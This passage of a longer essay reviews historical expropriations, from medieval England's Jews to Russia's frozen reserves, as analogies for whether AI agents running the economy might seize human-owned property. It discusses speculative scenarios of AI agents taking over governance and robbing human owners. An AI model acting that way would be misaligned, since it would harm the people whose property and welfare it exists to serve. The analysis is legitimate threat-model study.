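Beren Millidge, who doubts that shareholders could control AI agents, draws a gloomier lesson from Europe's landed aristocracy. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the governments when the Industrial Revolution began, so they seemed well placed to own the factories too. Within one or two centuries they had little power left, and in many countries this happened without violence.

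How much property a group kept might depend on whether it lived under the same law as the strong and whether the strong still had a use for it. It might also depend on how easily the strong could single the group out, who took its side, and whether it held something they wanted.

### The Jews of medieval England

In the mid-thirteenth century, England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in a population of about four million. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jews did most of the professional moneylending, and the lack of competition made it very profitable (Koyama 2010, *The political economy of expulsion*). They had no soldiers and relied on the king for protection. In 1190 a mob massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of what people owed them. The crown responded by requiring lenders to register every loan and keep the records in locked chests in the main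 towns. Royal officers helped the lenders collect their debts.

The chests protected the lenders from borrowers but also showed the king exactly how much he could take. According to Koyama, the king had to keep his promises to barons and knights because they had soldiers of their own and ties of oath and marriage to one another. Jews were outside that system, and lawyers described them as the king's serfs. In the 1230s, Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time from them and gave them several years to pay. Then his wars became more expensive and Parliament refused him new taxes. His officials counted every Jew over the age of twelve, sealed the chests and demanded £13,333, then another £40,000 in 1244.

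This ruined many of the richest lenders, and Koyama compares it to killing the goose that laid the golden eggs. But even a ruler with a long future could have gained by it. If the king collected each £3,000 over three years, he received £1,000 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, receiving that income forever was worth £19,000, about a third of the £53,333 he demanded in the two large taxes. This calculation leaves out the fines and death duties he also collected, and he may not have received the full £53,333.

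The lenders also lost their allies because of the taxes. They had to sell their loans cheaply to raise cash, and the courtiers who bought them seized the land of knights who couldn't pay. Many knights blamed the lenders. During a civil war in the 1260s, Jews were massacred in several towns, rebels broke open the chests, and the rebel leader Simon de Montfort cancelled debts to win support.

Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest in 1275, which ended most of their remaining usefulness to him. According to The National Archives' *Jews in England in 1290*, his statute also required every Jew over seven to wear a yellow felt badge, and Jews could sell property only with the king's permission. In 1290, Edward wanted Parliament to approve a new tax. According to the University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?*, Parliament granted him £116,000, the largest single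 tax of the Middle Ages, in return for expelling the roughly 3,000 Jews who remained. Reviews in History's *England's Jewish Solution* notes that an archbishop threatened to excommunicate anyone who harassed them as they left, but that nobody spoke against the expulsion itself.

The tax came to about £39 for each person expelled, or more than seven years' wages for a farm laborer. Koyama cites research finding that the king gained nothing directly from the expulsion, so he can't have expelled them mainly for their remaining property. Expelling them was worth more to him as a concession to other people. Ruth could be at risk in the same way even if she owned too little to be worth robbing. A government of AI agents might give up human property rights to win the support of a faction that disliked them, much as Edward gave up the Jews.

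### Monks who lived on rent

Monks and nuns came closer to being rentiers than almost anyone else in Tudor England. They lived largely on income from land, had no army, and had held their estates under English law for centuries. At the start of the 1530s there were about 12,000 of them, counting friars, in roughly 850 houses (Catholic Herald, *The Dissolution of the Monasteries*, a review of a recent history by James Clark), and by 1540 the houses had closed.

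Henry VIII broke with the Pope in 1534 and made himself head of the English Church. The next year his officials recorded the income of every monastic property, so he knew what he could gain. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) estimates that monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together owned about a third of the land.

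Parliament first closed the small monasteries, those with incomes below £200 a year, through an act of 1536. The act's preamble accused their monks of low morals while praising the larger monasteries. World History Encyclopedia's *Dissolution of the Monasteries* counts 399 closures under the act and another 67 houses that paid heavy fines to survive. More than two dozen heads of large monasteries sat in the House of Lords and had reason to fear they would be next. They didn't stop the act, and by 1540 they had lost their own houses too.

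Warnings had come even earlier. Heldring and colleagues note that the crown had closed priories belonging to French monasteries during the Hundred Years War, and that Cardinal Wolsey had dissolved about twenty houses to pay for a college and a school. In each case the other monasteries could tell themselves that the victims were foreign, small or badly run. This is a problem for Assadi's argument, which requires owners to see the robbery of others as a threat to themselves and to act on it early. By the time the remaining abbots learned in 1539 that the robbery would reach them too, it was too late to help the houses that had closed in 1536.

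Other landowners were right to feel safer. After seizing the monasteries, the crown took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, but it didn't seize lay estates in general. It sold most of the monks' manors to lay buyers for twenty times the land's annual income. The buyers often included the bailiffs and stewards who had managed the land for the monasteries, according to Heldring and colleagues. The AI agents that run Ruth's companies might be equally well placed to buy those companies. When the Catholic queen Mary brought England back under the Pope in the 1550s, Parliament made sure the buyers kept their land.

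A large rebellion in the north, the Pilgrimage of Grace, defended the monks in 1536 but failed. *The Dissolution of the Monasteries* (2011), an article in the journal *History*, argues that Henry cared more about asserting his authority, and about religious doubts over monastic life, than about money. At first he let monks from the small houses move to larger ones. The argument fits Assadi's view that ideology lies behind most total seizures, since religion gave Henry a reason to treat monks differently from other landowners. But he also sold the land to pay for a war with France, and it's hard to separate the two motives.

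Many monks received pensions, and senior ones did especially well. A monk could therefore lose his monastery's property and still have enough to live on. Slight concern for humans might lead AI agents to offer Ruth roughly the same arrangement.

### The Cherokee

By the 1820s, the Cherokee in Georgia and neighboring states had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States that recognized their land. Some owned plantations and enslaved people. They had done much of what American officials told them to do to keep their place beside white society.

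White Georgians wanted Cherokee land for cotton, and prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. Two years later, the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia went on distributing Cherokee land by lottery. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the homeland for $5 million and land in the West. Their elected government protested that the group had no authority to sign, but the Senate approved the treaty by a one-vote margin. In 1838, soldiers forced out most of the Cherokee who remained. By a common estimate, about 4,000 people died during the removal.

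Assadi argues that this was a mistake even in selfish terms. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would let them live on far less land and give up the rest. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, abandoned that policy, which Assadi blames on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks the broken promises made other tribes less willing to negotiate and later wars more costly.

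Assadi is probably right that broken treaties made later ones harder to believe, but he draws too sharp a contrast between the two presidents. In 1802, Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native title to land within the state. The next year, Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native leaders fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. Assadi, who says he is no expert on the period, described Jefferson's plan to Filan as a semi-coerced sale that was economically rational but not just. The historian Claudio Saunt, in *Unworthy Republic* (2020), emphasizes how much slaveholders and northern investors expected to earn from the land. They could profit from this robbery even if it was bad for the country, because soldiers and settlers farther west bore the harm of later wars.

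Filan drew a different worry from the case, that each AI might have only a 0.5 percent chance of taking human property, but once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. These small risks add up, as in Caplan's calculation about ems, and with 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would take human property is about 63 percent.

Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan answered that the country would have had a hard time policing its own president. The same problem arises whenever those taking the property also enforce the law. Assadi also accepted that if humans denied AIs all rights and a war followed, people might end up like the Cherokee, who got less than they were supposed to but still got something.

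### Land divided into private plots

After the Cherokee rebuilt their society in the West, they lost land again under a policy that made them private owners. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots, often 160 acres for the head of a family, and let the government sell much of the rest to settlers. Congress exempted the Cherokee at first but extended the policy to them in 1898.

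Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, they held about 48 million, a loss of roughly 65 percent. Settlers and companies acquired around 60 million acres as "surplus" land. Native owners lost most of the other lost land after it became ordinary private property. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it. After that, the owner could sell the plot but had to pay tax on it, and many sold because they were poor, in debt or behind on the tax.

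Many supporters of allotment believed that private property would help Native Americans and bring them into American society. Assadi wants AI agents to join the human system of property so that both sides depend on the same rules. Under separate rules, a tribe that owned land in common couldn't lose it parcel by parcel over unpaid taxes. Allotment removed that protection, which shows that a shared system can also expose weak owners to new losses.

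The tribes also could not hold Congress to its treaties. By the early twentieth century, Native Americans and Congress shared one legal system, but only Congress could change it. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe by passing a law.

### The Aboriginal people of Tasmania

Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of a total seizure that clearly benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas had separated the island from Australia thousands of years earlier, and he says its people had lost almost all technology, though some of the evidence is disputed. He says the Europeans had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

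The history fits his argument less well than it first appears to. The British began to settle Tasmania in 1803 and shared the island with Aboriginal people for about twenty years before the war. The worst fighting came in the 1820s, after the colonial government granted large areas of grassland to sheep farmers. British law counted Aboriginal people as subjects of the king but recognized no Aboriginal title to land, so colonists could take the land without breaking their own property rules. In 1828, the governor, George Arthur, declared martial law against Aboriginal people in the settled districts. The war killed more than 200 colonists and perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people.

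The colony eventually negotiated through an envoy, George Augustus Robinson, who from 1830 persuaded most of the survivors to leave their land. Officials moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, where disease killed many of them. In 1846, several of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they had given up their country in a bargain that the government then failed to honor.

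If Reynolds is right, the two sides could make an agreement, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce it after they had stopped fighting. Assadi correctly points out that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples didn't begin in one system of property. He accepts that the gap between humans and AI agents may become just as large, but he expects them to have shared a legal system for a long time by then.

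### Uganda's Asians

In August 1972, President Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave. Many descended from people who had come from India under British rule, and they owned a large part of the country's shops, factories and plantations. At least 50,000 left, with very little money. Amin's government handed out more than 5,000 businesses, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers and supporters.

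Almost all the usual reasons to expect safety applied to Uganda's Asians. They lived under the same courts as everyone else, did work the economy badly needed and had been there for generations, but they had no share in the army or the government. Amin said at first that he was expelling only noncitizens, but within weeks officials rejected many people's citizenship papers, so people who had first been allowed to stay had to leave.

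Amin presented the expulsion as an economic war on behalf of black Ugandans, so Assadi could attribute it to ideology, but a soldier who received a shop didn't need an ideology to want it. He gained the whole shop and bore only a tiny part of the damage to the economy, much like a single AI-run firm that robs Ruth. Later governments let former owners apply for their property, and many recovered some of it in the 1990s, about twenty years after losing it.

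### Britain's landed aristocracy

Fewer than 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom in the 1870s, and landowners still dominated both houses of Parliament. They lost that political control over the next few generations, as more men, and later women, gained the vote. The House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911, and Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary members from the Lords in 1999.

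Their wealth came under pressure at the same time. Cheap grain from overseas lowered farm rents from the 1870s. Parliament raised the top rate of tax on estates at death from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949 through ordinary legislation. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later historians consider this too high.

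Millidge is therefore right that owning the old capital didn't preserve power, but it preserved wealth for longer than his account suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of Britain's very richest people were still landowners until about 1880, a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Landed families also took part in the new industries. Heldring and colleagues cite research that found that the gentry (landed families who mostly ranked below the titled nobility) owned and operated almost half of the coal mines in central Lancashire between 1690 and 1739. Other landowners collected rent from mines under their land or cities built on it.

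Some of that wealth has lasted. In *Who Owns England?* (2019), Guy Shrubsole estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England. The Grosvenor family, whose land includes much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, was worth about £9 billion when the present Duke of Westminster inherited the title in 2016. Such families hold a far smaller share of the nation's wealth than their ancestors did, but they are not poor. Millidge expects humans' share of wealth to be diluted in a similar way.

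Aristocrats had advantages that Ruth would lack. They controlled Parliament for most of the Industrial Revolution and had decades to rearrange their estates before the highest taxes arrived. Outsiders could also join their class, whereas an AI agent can't become human. A successful brewer or banker could buy an estate, marry his daughter to an earl's son and receive a title, so many of the people who might have robbed landowners hoped to become landowners themselves.

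### India's princes

Assadi points out that British rulers didn't confiscate all property in India and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He has in mind Hyderabad, whose dynasty was older than British rule there. But Britain annexed several Indian states in the 1840s and 1850s, sometimes because a ruler had died without a biological son. It stopped after the rebellion of 1857, in which a number of princes had stayed loyal and helped defeat the rebels, and the princes were safer once Britain saw how useful they were.

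After India became independent in 1947, its new government persuaded more than 500 princes to give up their states. In return, they kept much of their private property and received tax-free pensions called privy purses, which the constitution guaranteed. Even the ruler of Hyderabad, who held out until the Indian army invaded in 1948, received a pension and remained extremely rich. So Assadi's date marks the end of the dynasty's rule more than of its wealth.

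The princes' pensions lasted a little over twenty years. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish them in 1970, but the constitutional amendment narrowly failed in the upper house. The president then withdrew his recognition of every prince by executive order, which the Supreme Court struck down that December. Gandhi called an election and won a large majority, which allowed her government to override the ruling in 1971 by amending the constitution to end the pensions.

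The pensions were a tiny part of the national budget, so a need for money doesn't explain why India stopped them. Many voters disliked paying hereditary rulers who no longer ruled. But many princes kept palaces and land, though taxes and limits on landholding reduced what they had, and some turned their palaces into hotels. It was easier to leave a palace alone than to keep paying a pension, and the same is true of Ruth's house and her dividends.

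### Comparing the cases

The table compares the groups. "Useful" means useful to those who held power at the time.

| Group | Shared law with the strong? | Useful? | Easy to single out? | Allies | What others wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews of England | Partly, as the king's serfs | Until taxes ruined them | Yes | The king, until 1290 | Relief from debts | Expulsion |
| English monasteries | Yes | Less after 1534 | Yes | Northern rebels | Land | Lost everything, but many monks got pensions |
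| Cherokee, 1830s | Through treaties | Little | Yes | The Supreme Court, almost half the House | Cotton land and gold | Lost their homeland, received land in the West |
| Native Americans, 1887–1934 | Increasingly | Little | Yes | Few in Congress | Farmland | Lost about 65% of their land |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | In name only | Little | Yes | Very few | Pasture | Lost all their land |
| Uganda's Asians | Yes | Very | Yes | Few in Uganda | Shops and farms | Lost nearly everything, recovered some later |
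| Britain's aristocracy | Yes | Partly | Not easily | Its own members in Parliament | Political power, tax revenue | Lost power, kept much land |
| India's princes | Yes, after 1947 | At first | Yes | The Supreme Court, for a time | An end to their privileges | Lost their states and pensions, kept much private property |

Assadi's point about contact between groups with no shared law best fits Tasmania, where the loss was most complete. It doesn't explain the seizures in England or Uganda, where victims and takers had lived under the same government for generations. He can explain those by ideology, but almost anyone who robs a weak group finds a belief to justify it. To tell whether the belief caused the robbery, we would need cases where people held the same belief about a group that owned nothing worth taking.

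A group's usefulness protected it only while the person making the decision benefited from it. Uganda's Asians were valuable to the whole country, but that didn't protect them from a president who wanted their property for his supporters. The two groups that kept the most had influence over lawmaking. Aristocrats sat in Parliament, and the princes had bargained over the terms on which they gave up their states. Their experience suggests that human owners should settle the terms of their protection while they still have something to bargain with, although the princes' later loss of their pensions shows that such terms may not last.

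These eight cases can't show how often weak groups lose their property. Historians write more about expulsions than about minorities who kept their property for centuries, and people brought these cases into the debate because they thought the cases supported an argument. A different eight might make survival look normal. Counting the cases would also be misleading because the Cherokee appear twice, and because one king protected the Jews of England for money while later kings robbed them under the same arrangement.

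The stronger group was also human in every case. Its members could hate a religion, pity an old monk or want an earl as a son-in-law. AI agents might have none of these motives, and they might feel neither racism nor shame. The stronger groups gained land for grazing sheep or growing cotton, whereas AI agents might want electricity, or nothing that humans own.

Most of the people who lost their property could still work, and some could move to another country. Many of Uganda's Asians arrived in Britain with almost nothing and owned businesses again within a generation, but Ruth couldn't start again that way.

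## What expropriations did to other owners

When a government takes a farmer's grain, he plants less the next year, but this doesn't show whether his neighbors are frightened too. Robbing Ruth would not itself stop any production, so her safety depends on whether it would frighten other owners. The useful evidence is therefore about owners who hadn't yet lost anything themselves. That evidence differs a great deal between general takings, which reach almost every owner, and selective ones, which hit a particular group.

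### War Communism

Guive Assadi's main example, War Communism, was a general expropriation. From 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks took over industry and trade and requisitioned the peasants' grain. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

Economic historians mostly support Assadi. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income year by year and found that large-scale industry produced 82 percent less in 1920 than in 1913. They estimate that grain output fell by 62 percent, which is a larger fall than Assadi gives. His figure is close to an official Soviet series published in 1987, which implies a fall of 41 percent. Markevich and Harrison suspect that Soviet statisticians raised the harvest figures for 1918 and 1919 to fit the official claim that peasants were hiding grain. But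 peasants did have good reason to hide it, so the true fall is uncertain.

Part of the decline also came before the Bolsheviks took power. The table gives output as a percentage of the 1913 level, within the Soviet Union's later borders.

| Year | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| 1918 | 31 | 74 | 61 | 50 |
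| 1919 | 17 | 49 | 53 | 43 |
| 1920 | 17 | 44 | 50 | 42 |
| 1921 | 16 | 49 | 45 | 38 |

By 1917, three years of world war had cut Russia's output per head by about a fifth. Output per head then halved in two years. A civil war began in the same period, but the steepest fall came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and was concentrated in the sectors that the state nationalized first.

*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012) also compares provinces with and without fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants sowed a fifth less land where there was fighting and 12 percent less where there was none. Rye yields in one region fell by more than 30 percent in the provinces with fighting and by more than 20 percent in those without. The economy also didn't revive when the fighting stopped. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the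 first cause of the collapse, though they say the subject still awaits a definitive study. Output of machinery, which included guns and shells for the world war, fell from 146 percent of its prewar level in 1917 to 31 percent in 1918, but some of that fall would have happened under any government that made peace.

Assadi is right that the seizures did enormous damage, but most of it came from how the victims themselves responded. Peasants stopped growing surplus grain because the state took their surplus and gave them almost nothing for it. AI agents who robbed Ruth would not lose production this way.

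Owners of small workshops are a better test of his premise. By the summer of 1918 they had watched the state take the banks, foreign trade and large factories, but it didn't extend nationalization to the smallest firms until November 1920. Small industry's output fell by only 6 percent in 1918, while that of large-scale industry fell by 57 percent. Small industry's output then fell by a third in 1919, which may have been due to fear or to shortages of fuel and materials. The data for small industry are poor, but they show little sign that the first nationalizations frightened small owners into stopping work.

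Perhaps the peasants should have been more frightened by the first seizures, though they gained from them when village communities took over most of the aristocrats' land. Within months, the government was sending armed brigades to take the peasants' grain. It blamed a minority of richer peasants at first, then made whole villages responsible for deliveries. The peasants went from beneficiaries to victims very quickly, as Assadi would predict, but that risk hadn't stopped them from helping to rob the landlords.

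The damage to trust also faded over time. In March 1921, the government began to restore markets and private trade. Total output passed its 1913 level in 1926/27, though output per head was still 3 percent below its 1913 level a year later. In the model of a coalition that seizes human wealth, a loss of trust that ends after five years deters seizure much less than a permanent one.

### Nationalized foreign companies

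Most governments that expropriate are more selective than the Bolsheviks. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted roughly 500 acts of expropriation against foreign investors in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting about 1,500 firms. In most of these countries, the government took particular firms and left the others in business. The number of expropriations per year peaked at more than 80 in the mid-1970s and fell steeply in the 1980s.

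*Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler 2011) builds on a count that extends this work to 1993 to 2006. Takings became more common again after the mid-1990s but stayed well below their 1970s level. Mining and oil companies were the most vulnerable, and takings rose and fell with mineral prices.

The number of expropriations depends on the definition. *Price or politics* (2006), a study of mining, counts any act that gives a country a larger share of a mine's output than its contract allowed, including a tax increase. It notes that when mineral prices were not as high as people had expected, mines earned too little for governments to want them. This supports the idea that owners are safer when they hold little worth taking, but offers less reassurance about times when they hold a lot.

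In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why mines are so exposed. He described an "obsolescing bargain", in which an investor has a strong position before it builds and a weak one afterwards. Suppose a copper mine costs $1 billion to build, and the company could recover only $100 million by closing it and selling the equipment. At a discount factor of 0.95, the company won't build unless it expects to keep at least $53 million a year. Once the mine is open, staying is worth more to the company than closing if it keeps a little over $5 million a year. A government can therefore promise the company $60 million a year, wait for the mine to open, and then tax away nine tenths of that without losing the mine.

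A manufacturer that brings in new technology every few years keeps more of its bargaining power, because the government also wants the next factory. Ruth is like the mining company after the mine has opened. The AI-run firms already have the factories her savings paid for, so she can bargain only over new investment, and only while they still need it.

Vernon's argument is about the victim's own leverage. Hajzler finds that foreign companies repeatedly returned to countries that had seized their predecessors' property, although the threat of other investors staying away is supposed to add to the deterrent. Bolivia, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela had all nationalized mines or oil fields before, some more than once, and still had foreign companies to expropriate in the 2000s.

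Hajzler reports that countries with recent expropriations have an unusually large share of their foreign investment in resources. This could mean that expropriation doesn't deter investors, or that it drives away investors in other sectors. Suppose a country has $40 billion of foreign investment in mines and $60 billion in factories. It seizes a mine, and the other mining companies stay because copper is valuable. If the manufacturers fear seizure and cut their investment to $20 billion, mining's share rises from 40 to 67 percent.

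Governments may also expropriate property even when this leaves the country worse off. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* tested whether selective expropriations follow a calculation of national welfare and found no support for this. The political self-interest of governments explained them better. A minister who needs to win an election next year can benefit from a nationalization even if it harms the economy over the next twenty years.

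*Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright 2008) studies expropriation together with default, in which a government stops paying its foreign lenders. Governments seized the most foreign firms in the 1970s, when few defaulted, and many defaulted in the 1980s, when seizures had become rare. Lenders kept lending to developing countries throughout the 1970s, even as those countries seized other foreigners' mines and oil fields. The lenders may have thought loans were too different from oil fields for them to learn much from the seizures.

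### Protected owners in Mexico

Assadi could answer that an economy can survive a few nationalized mines as long as most property stays secure. Mexico's history is harder for him to explain, because the government there never protected most property.

Mexico's presidency changed hands about 75 times between independence in 1821 and Porfirio Díaz's seizure of power in 1876. Over the next three decades, the country built railways, banks and modern factories. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer argue that this was possible under a dictator whom no court could restrain because Díaz only needed to convince a limited number of investors that he would protect them.

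His promise alone would have been worth little. But the government also gave these investors high profits, through tariffs and limits on competition, and the investors shared the profits with people whose support Díaz needed. For example, senior politicians sat on the board of the largest bank and collected fees. If Díaz had robbed the bank, he would also have robbed his own supporters, who could have turned against him. Haber, Razo and Maurer conclude that owners invest when their own property is safe, and care much less whether other people's is.

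The revolution that began in 1910 brought Mexico years of civil war, and in 1916 Venustiano Carranza's government seized the banks' gold and silver. Bank lending took years to recover. Yet manufacturers resumed production and investment fairly soon after the worst fighting ended, and oil companies expanded throughout the fighting. By 1921, Mexico produced about a quarter of the world's oil. In the 1920s, manufacturers had a new protector in the main trade union confederation, whose leader became minister of industry.

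The Mexican case is the most serious empirical objection to the claim that property protection has to be general. A government of AI agents could protect the firms that matter to it, rob Ruth and still see investment grow. Mexico might have grown faster under a general rule, because selective protection depends on monopolies and keeps out newcomers, but the people in charge weren't choosing on behalf of the whole economy.

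Many villages outside the arrangement lost land under Díaz, and dispossessed peasants eventually fought in the revolution that overthrew him. Ruth couldn't do the same against AI agents. She might do better to copy the bankers by giving a powerful group a share of her dividends in return for protection. But the protected owners in Mexico also had capital or knowledge that the government wanted. If Ruth has neither, her protectors could take the rest of her dividends too.

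### Zimbabwe's farms

Zimbabwe's farm seizures seem at first to strongly support Assadi's position. In 2000, about 4,500 large commercial farms, most of them white-owned, covered more than a quarter of the country. Supporters of President Robert Mugabe began occupying them that year, and the government took most of them within a few years. The economy shrank by more than 40 percent between 2000 and 2008.

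Some of the damage spread through credit. Farmers in Zimbabwe had borrowed against their land, and banks could no longer rely on title deeds as security, especially after a constitutional amendment in 2005 gave the seized land to the state and barred owners from challenging the seizures in court. In *The Loss of Property Rights and the Collapse of Zimbabwe* (2005), the economist Craig Richardson argues that this loss did more harm than the drought that the government blamed. A bank that had lent against Ruth's shares would face the same problem if a legislature cancelled them.

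In Zimbabwe, too, expropriation spread beyond its first victims. A law that took effect in 2008 required foreign-owned and white-owned companies above a certain size to transfer 51 percent of their shares to black Zimbabweans. A factory owner who thought in 2000 that only farms were at risk would have been wrong.

But it is hard to say how much of the collapse came from other owners' fear. The victims ran the farms, so the country lost their skills and harvests directly. The currency had crashed in 1997 after unbudgeted payments to war veterans, and the government had been fighting an expensive war in Congo. It later printed so much money that prices rose by billions of percent. Any of these would have driven investors away.

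Production of tobacco, Zimbabwe's main export crop, recovered without the land being returned to its former owners. The harvest fell from 237 million kilograms in 2000 to less than 50 million in 2008, then reached a record of nearly 300 million in 2023. Many of the new growers farm seized land and have no title to use as collateral, so tobacco merchants lend them seed and fertilizer and are repaid from the crop. In 2020 the government agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but not for the land itself. It made the first small payments under the agreement only in 2025.

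### Russia's frozen reserves

A more recent case makes it easier to separate the effects on other owners from the effects on the victim, because the victim wasn't using the asset to produce anything. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments blocked Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves, nearly half the total. About €210 billion of this is in the European Union, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia still legally owns the money but can't withdraw it. Since 2024, the EU has sent Ukraine most of the profit that Euroclear earns by investing the blocked cash.

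In December 2025, the EU froze Russia's central bank reserves indefinitely, replacing a freeze that its members had to renew every six months. Its leaders then considered using the reserves to back a large loan to Ukraine but couldn't agree, so they left the reserves frozen without confiscating them and decided to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit instead.

This restraint is some of the best evidence that a strong party can fear the precedent effect. The EU urgently needed money, most of its voters had no sympathy for the owner, and the assets were already in its hands. The European Central Bank still warned that confiscation could make other countries less willing to hold euros. Even a small reaction could outweigh the gain. At a discount factor of 0.95, a one-time gain of €210 billion is worth about €11 billion a year. Eurozone governments owe roughly €14 trillion, so confiscation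 would lose them money if it permanently raised their interest rates by more than about 0.08 percentage points. But Belgium also feared lawsuits and retaliation against European assets in Russia, and Ruth can't threaten anything comparable.

The freeze seems to have alarmed some governments much more than others. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their earlier average, and about 860 tonnes in 2025, according to World Gold Council figures from January 2026. A country can store gold at home, where no foreign government can freeze it. The European Central Bank's *The International Role of the Euro* (2025) found that gold's share of reserves had risen more in countries politically close to China and Russia. It also found that, of the ten largest yearly increases in a country's gold share since 1999, five were in countries that had faced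 sanctions that year or the year before.

Most governments kept the bulk of their money where it was. The dollar's share of the world's foreign-currency reserves fell from about 59 percent at the end of 2021 to about 57 percent in 2025, partly because the dollar lost value. Rising gold prices also exaggerate the move into gold when it is measured by value.

Governments that could imagine a conflict with the West therefore protected themselves, while America's allies had little reason to. AI agents that own property would probably divide in the same way after a seizure of human property. Those that thought their own assets might be seized one day would hide or move them, and those that felt sure only humans would be targeted would do very little.
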